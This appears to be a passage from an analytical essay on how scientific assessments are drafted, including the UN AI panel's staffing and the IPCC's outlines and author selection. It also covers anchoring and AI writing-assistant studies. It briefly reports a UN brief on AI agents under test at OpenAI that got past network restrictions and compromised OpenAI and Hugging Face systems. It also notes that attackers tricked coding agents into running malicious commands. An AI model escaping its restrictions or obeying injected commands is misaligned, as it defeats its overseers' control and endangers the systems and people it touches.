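The page doesn't describe what the rapporteurs did. In most UN meetings, a rapporteur records the discussion and reports what the group concluded. If these nine did the same, they had some influence on the content, much like the staff who collate comments for the International AI Safety Report. Whoever drafts the next version will probably start from the rapporteur's note, which the experts can correct only if they read it and remember the meeting differently.

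Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's own research institution, gave "Editing and Drafting Support" to the panel's 40 experts. The report names the three but doesn't record which passages they worked on. It credits the text to the panel as a whole, so readers can't tell which experts wrote which parts, or whether a given expert wrote any of it. Readers of the International AI Safety Report can at least find out who its writers were.

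The same page thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, for money and help in kind. It says the panel could not have done its work without this support, but gives no amounts. The reliance on donors contrasts with the phrase "within existing resources", which a South African journalist had quoted to Guterres at the February press conference, objecting that there were no resources. Guterres replied that he was confident of finding the funding.

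Donors affect how the panel works, though they are unlikely to have influenced a particular finding, and nothing published suggests that they did. Bengio told governments that the Madrid meeting had settled the report's structure and scope, and asked them to keep paying for more such meetings. If the money runs out, the panel will have to do everything online, and the staff and most active members may have to do more of the work of keeping the text coherent.

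### Who the drafting staff answer to

According to a footnote on the staff page, the three people from the United Nations University report to the panel on the content and language of what they write, and to the university on administration. The stated purpose of this split is to protect the panel's scientific independence. In practice they also answer to the secretariat, because they have to follow its timelines and coordination requirements and share what they produce.

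If an official in Gill's office asked a drafter to soften a sentence about a donor country, the drafter would have good grounds to refuse, because only the panel decides on content. The arrangement's most useful feature is probably that the people who help write the report don't work for the office that raises the money.

It does not limit the drafters' own judgement. A drafter who turns six pages of a working group's notes into two must omit most of them, and the panel can hold the drafter to account only for the choices its members notice. Forty people are also too many to supervise drafters well. Day to day, the drafters presumably dealt with the co-chairs, the editorial group or whichever members replied to their emails. The footnote doesn't specify who speaks for the panel when members disagree.

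The footnote also doesn't keep the secretariat away from the text. The drafters have to share their work, so ODET's staff can read and comment on it. The footnote doesn't cover the rapporteurs at all. They come from agencies with their own programmes to defend, which is the rivalry Oweke describes. A UNESCO official who takes notes on AI in education may be perfectly fair, but the reporting line wouldn't be what made them fair.

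### Does the secretariat direct the work?

The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. This claim has decent support. The members have the status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. Bengio told governments that the panel was independent even of the UN. No member appears to have publicly complained of staff interference.

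But the same passage of the FAQ describes the secretariat's role as logistical, administrative "and other substantive support as requested by the Panel". That goes further than the logistics-only role that Oweke says governments wanted. It matters that the panel must request this help, because experts who ask for three drafters when they have six weeks to write a report are hardly having their work taken away from them. The drafters will still influence the report, and the experts accept that influence when they ask for the help.

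Ressa takes threats to the panel's independence seriously, but she didn't mention the staff as one when she spoke to the General Assembly. She said that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, and that they had "held the line".

UN officials have had much more freedom in publicity. In the UN press release of July 2026, Gill described the realities in the report as "independently verified". The panel had not claimed this. It had quickly reviewed existing research and called the result preliminary. At the launch, Guterres drew his own lesson from the report and told governments "do not wait", then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. Minutes later, Bengio and Ressa explained to reporters why the panel makes no recommendations, although the audience had already heard one from Guterres. Bengio said recommendations would politicise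 the panel's work, which may be true.

### The September brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It relies on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluator METR and wider research. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might come, and it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments rather than recommendations.

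The panel issued the report as an "advance unedited version", a label the UN uses for documents released before official editing is finished. Later versions will appear at the same link, with a list of the earlier ones. Outsiders will be able to see what changed between public versions, but not what changed before the first one.

Skipping the editing gives UN editors less chance to change the experts' meaning, but it also suggests that everyone was in a hurry, including the experts who were supposed to check the draft. The incident ran until July, so the panel had at most a few months to collect the evidence, write the brief and agree on it. Oweke had warned in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The press release also shows signs of haste, as it prints the same long sentence twice in one quotation.

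That release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), attributes the findings to the panel, which it describes as 40 independent experts, and names no drafters. It quotes two members, Bengio and Qinghua Lu, an Australian specialist in AI engineering and safety. The two also wrote an article for the magazine *IEEE Software*, "AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later", listed next to the brief in the references of *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026). This makes them plausible drafters of the brief, but it doesn't show that they wrote it or that any of its text came from the article.

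Reusing members' published work would not be improper, since the UN picked them for their expertise and adapting an existing text is a quick way to produce a brief. The concern would be that the other 38 members received a finished argument from one of their co-chairs, had little time to examine it closely, and acted more as reviewers than as authors. A short note on who drafted the brief, what earlier text it used and how many members commented would let readers judge how far it was the work of the whole panel.

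Many people will know the brief only through the press release, which lists two of ODET's communications staff as its contacts. The release warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The official summary on the brief's web page is more restrained, calling the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of "one possible route" to losing control of AI.

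## Fixing the outline and choosing the authors

An IPCC report begins as a list of chapter titles and bullet points, and governments agree on that list before anyone appoints the lead authors. Until the fourth assessment, completed in 2007, the lead authors were chosen first. This changed partly because the managers of the third assessment found that their authors lacked the expertise for some sections, according to *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a chapter of Hannah Hughes's book on the IPCC. The change was sensible, but it means most of the people who write a report have no say in what it covers.

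### From vision paper to outline

Hughes traces the outline through the IPCC's archives in another chapter, *A New Assessment Cycle*. The IPCC chair writes one of the first documents, a "vision paper", with the secretariat's help. Before the fifth assessment, Rajendra Pachauri used his to stress economics and sustainable development. His successor, Hoesung Lee, wanted "solution-focused" reports that would support the Paris Agreement. The secretariat compiles comments on the paper, and governments discuss them.

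Governments also elect a new bureau, and some lobby hard over who gets elected. Leaked cables from 2008 show US officials asking the IPCC chair and several delegations to help get Chris Field elected as a co-chair of Working Group II, but not alongside the Iranian candidate. Field was elected with an Argentinian co-chair.

The outline is ready about fourteen months after the election. The main event is a scoping meeting that lasts up to a week. Under the IPCC rules, governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate participants, and each working group's bureau chooses among them. The meeting for the fifth assessment had 186 participants, most of whom had worked with the IPCC before.

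The co-chairs and support units come to the meeting with a paper on gaps in the last report and likely advances in research, with a first draft of the outline that insiders call a "straw man". After the meeting, the co-chairs and unit staff polish the new outline and send it to governments for comment. The bureaux then revise it, which took a day for the fifth assessment.

So the same few people write both the version that the experts discuss and the version that governments first read. The experts can still add a chapter or reject the initial outline. But neither the scoping rules nor the IPCC's annex on roles mentions the support units. Outsiders also see little of the process. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010, called scoping "opaque to those who have not participated".

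### What governments change

Governments approve the outline line by line, as they later do with the summary. Hughes compares the draft outlines with the approved versions. The examples below are from Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change.

| Chapter | Proposed outline | Approved outline |
|---|---|---|
| National policies, fifth assessment | Separate bullets on how policies performed in developed and in developing countries | One bullet on both, taking account of "development level and capacity" |
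| Finance, sixth assessment | Finance needed for the Paris temperature targets and national climate pledges | Investment needs under different paths for cutting emissions, plus a separate bullet on developing countries |
| Finance, sixth assessment | Financial accountability, including disclosure of climate risks to assets | No such bullet |
| Finance, sixth assessment | "Successful case studies" | "Case studies" |

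Countries disagreed over the bullets on national policies. Switzerland said it was hard to distinguish developed from developing countries. The Netherlands, Britain and Mexico suggested making levels of development a subject for analysis, but Saudi Arabia replied that the UN climate convention already makes the distinction. In Hughes's reading, Saudi Arabia didn't want IPCC authors to undermine its status as a developing country while countries were negotiating a new climate agreement.

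China and Saudi Arabia wanted a reference to money flowing to developing countries. The EU, Germany and Ireland objected that this came too close to prescribing policy. The new bullet on developing countries looks like the compromise.

Governments don't always get the changes they want. China proposed deleting a reference to black carbon, or soot, from an outline on the physical science, but gave in after the United States, Britain, Austria and Canada objected. If it had succeeded, authors would have had less reason to assess how much soot contributes to warming, and reviewers would have had less text to comment on.

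An outline fixes topics, not findings, so a bullet on how well policies work can lead to almost any conclusion. The most effective change is therefore to delete a topic, because authors can't reach an awkward conclusion on a subject they don't assess. Even deletion doesn't always keep a topic out of the report. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming referred to national climate pledges, although Saudi Arabia insisted that governments had agreed to leave them out of the outline. Hughes calls the outline a form of contract, which Saudi Arabia tried to enforce by having its disagreement recorded in the minutes.

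### How nominees become authors

The IPCC secretariat invites nominations, usually for about three months, and each government's contact office looks for candidates. For the fifth assessment, the British government received 154 applications and forwarded all of them. Many poorer countries have no comparable system. When the IPCC surveyed its members about the fourth assessment, half of the developing and transition countries that replied had nominated nobody, compared with fewer than a tenth of developed countries. Only 38 of 194 countries replied, and the rest were probably even less active.

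The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) warns prospective nominees that selection is "highly competitive". Adam Standring reports in *Participation* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) that the IPCC chose 831 experts from 3,598 nominations for the fifth assessment and 721 from 2,858 for the sixth, roughly one in four each time.

Under IPCC rules, the working group bureaux choose the authors. In practice, support unit staff begin by measuring each candidate's research record, using citation counts and scores such as the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. The co-chairs, staff and other bureau members then fill gaps, and may contact people informally to offer them a leading role. The final selection has to balance expertise, region and gender, and include both IPCC veterans and newcomers.

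Finally, the lists go to the full bureau, which can send them back. It did so for the fifth assessment, when it asked Working Group I to reconsider its geographical balance. The bureau can easily check where authors come from, but it would have much more trouble noticing that everyone on a chapter team favoured the same kind of economic model, because nobody lists authors by school of thought.

Bureau members vary greatly in how closely they check authors and drafts. One member told the 2010 review that only one of six colleagues had been "really helpful" with screening authors and criticising early drafts, though the others might have described it differently. When bureau members don't help, a co-chair and the staff do the work.

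Governments have reason to care who is chosen as an author. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that a shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. An author's nationality may therefore matter even when the government no longer has any say over that author.

### The authority of support staff

Researchers who study the IPCC usually ask how scientists and governments influence each other. Hughes (2024), in *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*, writes that she started with the same question. But during her first interviews, in 2010, people described work that the report depended on but that was neither scientific nor political. Support units that earlier scholars had barely mentioned did much of this work.

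She argues that the units get administrative authority from their access to the authors and the unfinished report, and from the IPCC's dependence on them. Their staff introduce new authors to the process and teach them how to work. Government delegates and bureau members ask them about the draft before meetings. The unit heads are often established scientists and former IPCC authors, so their advice on content also carries weight.

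This authority is shared unevenly. Each working group normally has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The unit is supposed to serve both, but its staff mainly serve the co-chair they work beside, whose government pays for them. Hughes concludes that the other co-chair has less chance to influence the report.

Access to journals is a less obvious example. For the fourth assessment, Working Group I's unit persuaded several publishers to give authors free access. The plan was to extend free access to every group for the fifth, but Working Group III could only offer a database and encourage authors to share papers. Some authors from developing countries had to ask colleagues or friends to email them articles. This administrative failure made it harder for them to find and assess the evidence.

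Over 12 years of research, Hughes conducted 41 interviews, in 2010–11 and 2019, and visited support units at Stanford University and Imperial College London. Besides timing the speakers at the 2010 plenary, she observed two sessions in 2022 at which governments approved summaries. Her evidence about who does what is strong, especially because she could compare people's accounts with IPCC documents and her own observations.

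Interviewees can still only guess how much difference the staff made. For example, Hughes, citing one interview, writes that the personal networks of a co-chair and staff "can be overrepresented" at a scoping meeting unless the wider bureau objects. This is plausible, since people tend to suggest experts they know, but to measure the effect, a researcher would need the successive lists of candidates and a record of who added or removed each name.

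Staff influence can also widen the range of authors. Standring cites research in which co-chairs and unit staff described looking for women and experts from poorer countries whom a ranking by publications would have missed. Women made up 8% of authors in the first assessment and 32% in the sixth. The staff weren't responsible for all of that increase, because the selection rules and the scientific workforce also changed, but it would be odd to call their contribution bias.

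### Who the authors are and whom they cite

Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, studied the CVs of authors in the fifth assessment. They recorded where the authors had trained and worked, and which of them had written papers together. American and British institutions dominated as places of training. A few authors had written papers with many of the others.

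Corbera explained in a blog post that the official list makes the group look more diverse, because it doesn't show that authors from many countries had trained in the same two countries. He also thought this might be a structural problem that the IPCC couldn't solve. A count of nationalities can overstate how many separate research traditions a report draws on, though a scientist who trained in London doesn't necessarily think like a British one.

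Two of the same researchers, Hughes and Paterson (2017), then counted how often the report cited each of its 279 authors in *Narrowing the climate field*. They also looked at the authors' past IPCC service and surveyed 275 authors and co-chairs. Work by 38 people, about one author in seven, received 53% of the report's citations to its own authors' work. Another 71 authors had no citations, apart from any to earlier IPCC reports. This group included nearly half of the authors from the global South and 12% of those from the North.

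Hughes and Paterson also identified a core group of 44: the most heavily cited authors and the 20 who did most to link others in the network of joint papers. Of these, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Only 32% were new to IPCC reports, whereas the IPCC put the share of newcomers among all fifth-assessment authors at 73%. The IPCC's figure covers all the working groups, so the two populations differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

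Experience may help because veterans know how the process works and already know each other. They also know that the leaders encourage authors to publish studies that fill gaps in time for the next report. Some authors therefore help create the literature they later assess. The report cited 73 papers by Detlef van Vuuren, who had worked on the previous assessment, and 93% of them had appeared since that assessment.

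A more innocent explanation for much of this is that the IPCC looks for leading researchers, who publish a lot, collect citations and get invited back. A new assessment should also cite mostly recent papers. Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly for their citations, so we should expect the group to look powerful on that measure.

The survey offers some evidence that status affected the writing itself. One author from the South described feeling "alone", and another said that the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves". However, only 62 people (23%) replied, and authors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Neither study tests whether a different team would have reached different conclusions about climate policy.

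The IPCC has continued to change its mix of authors. In Working Group III's team for the sixth assessment, 47% of the 278 experts were new to the process and 41% came from developing or transition countries, according to the IPCC. The reported share of newcomers for the fifth assessment was 73%. Having fewer newcomers may help a team meet deadlines, but it also gives veterans more chances to carry an old framing into a new report. Venturini, De Pryck and Ackland have studied people who link the IPCC's separate groups. Such people can spot contradictions between chapters but can also spread one view across them.

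### An ice sheet split across chapters

The best-known case of an outline affecting a conclusion concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by several metres. The sea-level chapter of the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, called a large contribution from this ice sheet very unlikely before 2100.

The fourth assessment had no such chapter. One team covered observations of ice, another the oceans and past sea level rise, a third ancient climates and a fourth projections. The report ended up with no projection for the ice sheet. Its summary projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by the end of the century, excluding any future rapid changes in ice flow. The report stated this exclusion openly and warned that it couldn't give an upper bound, but a hurried reader could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

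O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to work out what had happened. New observations showed glaciers speeding up in ways that existing models couldn't reproduce, so the old confidence was no longer justified. But they also blamed the way the IPCC had chosen its authors and divided them into teams, which left some of the people who knew most about the ice sheet out of the discussions where others decided what to project.

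Their case is persuasive because it identifies a specific way the outline could have led to a missing number. But the science and the chapter plan changed in the same report, so their effects can't be separated cleanly. The fifth assessment had a sea level chapter again and included rapid ice flow in its projections, but better models were also available by then, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter either. At the least, the outline made a hard judgement harder, which didn't require anyone to slant the text.

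### The same names in AI reports

The names listed in AI reports can give a first idea of how closely the reports are connected. Five useful lists come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UN panel, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and the *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 paper on priorities for AI safety research. These are different kinds of document; the EU code, for instance, sets out how companies can comply with the law.

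The rule here is to count a person who appears in at least two of these lists:

- the chair, the chair's two advisers and the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report
- the 40 members of the UN panel
- the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU code
- the named authors of the California report
- the named authors of the Singapore Consensus

This leaves out senior advisers, government nominees, reviewers and staff. At least nine people qualify.

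| Person | International report | UN panel | EU code | California | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | Chair of a working group | – | Author |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | – | Vice-chair | Lead writer | – |
| Stephen Casper | Writer | – | – | – | Author |
| Sören Mindermann | Adviser to the chair | – | – | – | Author |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer | – | – | – | Author |
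| Daniel Privitera | Adviser to the chair | – | Vice-chair | – | – |
| Anka Reuel | – | – | Vice-chair | Author | – |
| Scott Singer | Writer | – | – | Lead writer | – |
| Dawn Song | – | – | – | Author | Author |

Seven of the nine are among the 36 people who led, planned or wrote the International AI Safety Report, so about a fifth of that group worked on at least one of the other documents. Nine is a minimum, and counting advisers and reviewers would add more names.

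People who work on several reports are likely to bring the same definitions, favourite studies and ways of dividing up the subject to each, so the overlap is a reason to suspect that the reports share a framing. This is particularly true where someone has a leading role in more than one, as Bengio does.

But some overlap is also to be expected in a small field. If the organisers of two reports each chose 30 people at random from the same 400 qualified experts, an average of 2.25 people would appear on both lists (30 × 30 ÷ 400). Nobody knows how many people are qualified, so it is hard to say whether nine is a lot. Co-authors can also disagree, and someone who worked on both reports may have written about different subjects in each.

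The count is more useful for finding reports that readers shouldn't treat as independent opinions, such as the two that Bengio leads. Singer and Bommasani, the two lead writers of the California report, also wrote for the International AI Safety Report, so the same caution applies to any conclusion the two reports share.

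## Selecting evidence and writing the first draft

Once the outline is fixed and the authors are chosen, a drafter turns the bullet points into prose. Reviewers can later object to any sentence they read, but by then the drafter has chosen which studies to cite, which finding to put first, what to present as typical and what to leave out.

These choices matter even when drafters agree on the facts. On jobs, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first reports that employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It then cites Danish data showing almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. Bengio and colleagues first report no effect on overall employment, then add signs of falling demand for people early in their careers. Both passages are defensible,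 but a minister who reads the panel's version will probably think about labour institutions, while one who reads Bengio and colleagues will probably think about young graduates. The panel's comparison is also a little shaky, because the American figure covers only young people.

A drafter can report the usual result or the most striking one. The UN panel writes that attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in "up to 84%" of attempts. The figure is accurate, but it is the highest rate, and many readers will remember it without the "up to".

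Omissions are harder to spot. The panel explains three times why language models state falsehoods so fluently, and each time it argues that many changes to a true sentence leave it grammatical, but far fewer leave it true. The argument comes from a magazine article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf wrote with Léon Bottou. It is a good explanation, but in 2025 OpenAI researchers offered another, which the panel doesn't mention. They argued that training and tests reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Their explanation points more directly to a remedy, which is to change how developers score their models.

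Experts naturally cite work they know, including their own. At least 17 of the panel's 386 references were written or co-written by a panel member. That is a modest share, and 40 leading researchers can be expected to have written some work worth citing.

### Who writes a chapter

The best evidence on how chapter teams divide the writing comes from *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024). The research team attended twelve lead author meetings during the sixth assessment, some online, and conducted more than 200 interviews over five years. The IPCC had never let researchers into these meetings before. It still gave the team no official access to the groups writing the chapters, though some groups invited them in. The team therefore learned more about how authors described the work than about how particular sentences changed.

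Most chapters had 10 to 15 authors, who contributed very unevenly. One experienced coordinating lead author wrote nothing and only commented, edited and pulled the chapter together. In a chapter on physical science, the coordinating lead authors wrote much of the text because the lead authors hadn't delivered theirs on time. Another interviewee complained that some colleagues did "zero work", while contributing authors, who rank lower and don't attend the meetings, did more than the lead authors. Those colleagues might disagree, but many interviewees described the same imbalance.

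In *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, Hughes explains that coordinating lead authors have so much influence because the text keeps coming back to them, even though many experts work on it. Their editorial power also grows with the time and help they have, such as a research assistant who compiles reading lists. Each chapter usually has one coordinating lead author from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. Hughes's interviews all indicated that the one from the developed country took the lead, though most of the interviews date from 2010 and 2011.

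During the sixth assessment, O'Reilly and colleagues observed that the views of established white men from Europe and North America were often over-represented in the final report. This was partly because authors settled questions over drinks at the hotel, when parents were looking after children and authors from poorer countries had gone back to cheaper hotels farther away. People working in their third language also found it harder to interrupt. Nobody knows what the quieter authors would have written, so the effect on the conclusions is unclear.

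Support units can influence a draft before anyone starts writing. According to Hughes, their staff prepare guidance notes for the authors' first meeting, summarising what governments said about the outline and where they disagreed. The notes help scientists who know little about climate diplomacy. They may also encourage an author to avoid a contentious point from the start.

Authors can resist the people running an assessment. One interviewee told O'Reilly and colleagues about a group that refused to work for several months after the unfair dismissal of a support unit member. The group returned on condition that the person responsible would not interfere in the writing. This is one person's account of an extreme case, but it shows that leaders depend on the goodwill of unpaid authors.

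### The assistants who manage the references

For the fifth assessment, two of the IPCC's working groups recruited volunteer assistants called chapter scientists. According to Earthzine, an online magazine about Earth observation, they were often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers based in the same country as one of the coordinating lead authors. Chris Field, co-chair of Working Group II, told the magazine that they kept contributions on schedule and made sure "references didn't get lost".

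Schulte-Uebbing, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Chapter scientists in the IPCC AR5*, concluded that the chapter scientist programme let authors concentrate on the science and improved the quality of the assessment. They recommended recruiting early-career scientists through an open call, paying them, covering their travel costs, and involving them closely in the work. Their conclusion is believable, given the amount of literature, though it is hard to say how much the chapters improved.

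Involving assistants closely also gives them more influence. O'Reilly and colleagues met one chapter scientist who mostly checked references, and heard of another who wrote a large part of a chapter without becoming a lead author. Even an assistant who only checks references can change a conclusion by noticing that a paper doesn't support the sentence citing it. An assistant who builds the reading list influences which papers the authors see.

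An open call for volunteers solves only part of the fairness problem. Hughes found that many authors from developed countries had government or institutional support, but there was no money to give authors from developing countries similar help. A volunteer who works in the same building as one coordinating lead author will probably be more useful to that author than to one on another continent.

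### When one kind of study dominates

The IPCC's longest-running argument about selecting evidence is over critics' claim that Working Group III relies too much on integrated assessment models. These computer models combine the economy, energy use and the climate, and researchers use them to work out, for example, the cheapest way to meet a temperature target.

*Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* harshly criticises chapter 3 of the working group's report for the sixth assessment. Both of the chapter's coordinating lead authors were senior members of the modellers' consortium, although the lead authors came from a wider range of disciplines. As evidence that the chapter made too little use of that range, the critique cites comments that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the working group, made on the first full draft. Her comments are more persuasive than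 the critique's talk of "exclusionary and exploitative" behaviour, because she had helped to run the process. But they concern an early draft, which the authors still had time to change.

*Past peak prominence* shows that Working Group III cited more modelling studies in the sixth assessment than before, but that they made up a smaller share of its references. The IPCC may have contributed to this decline, since an expert meeting had recommended adding critics of the models to the author teams, and new chapters made room for other research. But the paper attributes the decline mainly to modelling having become a smaller part of the research on cutting emissions. If so, drafters may have followed the literature rather than corrected a bias. The share of references also doesn't show which studies a chapter's main conclusions depend on.

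A request for an assessment can prompt the research it draws on. In 2015 the countries in the UN climate convention invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming. Some experts doubted that enough peer-reviewed research existed, because most studies had used 2°C as the lower limit. The invitation, and the calls for new studies that the IPCC publicised, gave the drafters much more evidence to choose from for the report, which came out in 2018.

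### Preprints and company papers in AI assessments

New research on AI is plentiful, but much of it has not been peer-reviewed, and much of it comes from the companies that build the systems. The interim International AI Safety Report acknowledged in 2024 that some of its sources were not peer-reviewed. It listed signs of a good source, including an original contribution, clear methods, fair treatment of objections, openness about limitations and influence among scientists. These criteria are sensible, though the last favours work that is already well known. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

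Bengio and colleagues also put asterisks on some references. In the January 2025 edition, an asterisk means that an AI company published the work, or that it is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for such companies. Peer-reviewed papers by company researchers don't get one. For example, the reference for AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of biological molecules, has no asterisk.

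The UN panel's Preliminary Report contains no rule for choosing sources and doesn't mark company research. The table shows the results of applying the asterisk rule to the first 50 works cited in the International AI Safety Report's opening chapter and to two parts of the UN report.

| Passage | Works cited | Company works |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: table of example AI systems | 39 | 31 |
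| Bengio and colleagues: first pages explaining how the systems work | 11 | 2 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: opening chapter | 18 | 7 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: section on measuring AI | 17 | 3 |

The figure of 31 out of 39 is mostly no cause for alarm, because the table lists products, and a company's own announcement is a reasonable source for the fact that a product exists. Company works are much rarer in the explanatory pages, which contain the scientific claims. Six of the seven company works in the UN panel's opening chapter are the developers' own safety policies and announcements about a new model.

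The lack of peer review is the bigger gap. The panel lists four of the 17 works in the UN section on measurement as peer-reviewed papers and nine as preprints. The other four are an official web page, two incident databases and the International AI Safety Report.

A count of references also doesn't show how much a claim depends on each one. To show what AI can do in health care, the UN panel describes an assistant in a national health app that was 93% accurate at assessing patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The only source for this claim is a trade magazine article, one of 386 references. The article's web address shows that the assistant uses GigaChat, the model of the Russian bank Sber, but the panel doesn't name the developer in the sentence.

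### Relying on the companies under assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that public assurance depends mostly on the companies' goodwill. Yet some of the panel's most striking evidence comes from those companies, so critics could object that the panel ignores its own warning.

The clearest case is a two-page box on cyberattacks. The panel writes that a new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software. It also reports that the latest models succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks in a standard test, up from 66.6% for the previous generation. The box cites only Anthropic, which built the model; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and an update to the International AI Safety Report. The test scores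 have no citation, so readers can't tell who ran the test.

The panel doesn't answer this objection directly, but its report suggests a reply. Even government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, so a panel that refused to use company evidence would have had to leave out one of the year's most important developments. Mozilla's bug counts also provide a partial check. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate its own product's flaws. The drafters call this a 1,000% surge, but their own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%.

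This reply justifies using the evidence, but not leaving it unlabeled. A few words such as "according to Anthropic's own tests" would have let readers apply the panel's warning to its own examples.

### Measuring the pull of a first draft

The evidence so far shows that drafters make important choices, but not that those choices remain in the final text, since a panel might rewrite everything. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem called anchoring, in which people tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they know it is arbitrary.

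Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure of it in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). Researchers give one group a high starting value and a similar group a low one, then compare their answers:

**Anchoring index = (median answer of the high group − median answer of the low group) ÷ (high starting value − low starting value)**

The index is 0 if the starting value made no difference and 1 if the answers ended up as far apart as the starting values.

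Suppose two similar panels estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause a major power cut within five years. They receive the same studies, but one panel's draft gives 5% and the other's gives 20%. After discussion, the median answer is 8% in the first panel and 14% in the second. The medians differ by 6 percentage points and the drafts by 15, so the index is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the gap between the drafts remained after discussion.

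The index doesn't show which panel was right. If the studies support an estimate of 14%, the low draft misled its panel and the high draft did no harm. The index can also exaggerate a trivial effect. If the drafts give 9% and 11% and the panels end at 9.5% and 10.5%, the index is 0.5, but the gap between the panels is only one point and few governments would care. It is best to report both the index and the gap.

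Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students to estimate quantities they knew little about, and the average anchoring index was about 0.5. Experts do only slightly better. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students value a real house, and varied the asking price in the information they received. Kahneman later put the index at 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students. The agents also denied that the asking price had affected them, so asking panel members whether a draft influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did.

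A draft is also more than a number. It contains reasons and citations, and a reader who moves towards it may have learned something.

### Experiments with AI-written text

Recent research on AI writing tools is closer to the situation of a panel working from a draft. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an AI assistant configured to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. These participants were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote without help, and their answers to a later survey also shifted in that direction.

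Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't remove the effect. Suggestions that appeared during writing influenced participants more than similar arguments presented as fixed text. This suggests that a slanted AI tool might affect the person drafting an assessment with it more than the panel that later reads the draft.

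A good draft can also reduce disagreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

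The result is encouraging for anyone who has to find wording that 40 experts will accept. But the researchers trained the system to write statements that members would endorse, and the system didn't check facts. A scientific panel needs statements that are true as well as acceptable, and the vaguest wording may be the easiest to accept.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) checked the accuracy of 4,900 summaries by ten language models against the original scientific texts. A typical fault was to turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Some of the models did this in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralise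 more. The models tested are now several generations old. Current models may do better, but in the study newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

People may overgeneralise as well as machines, and the text of a report doesn't show which was responsible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in the body of its report that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs", omits the United States and changes the starting year to 1945.

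How a developer trains a model also affects how persuasive its text is. The UN panel cites a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which training after the initial stage raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%. Other work the panel cites suggests that persuasive models tend to be less accurate. A drafter who asks a model for a convincing paragraph may therefore get one that is convincing partly because it leaves out caveats.

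### From volunteers to expert panels

The effects may be smaller for panel members, who have more expertise and more at stake than these volunteers. A member who spots a slanted sentence can also alert the rest.

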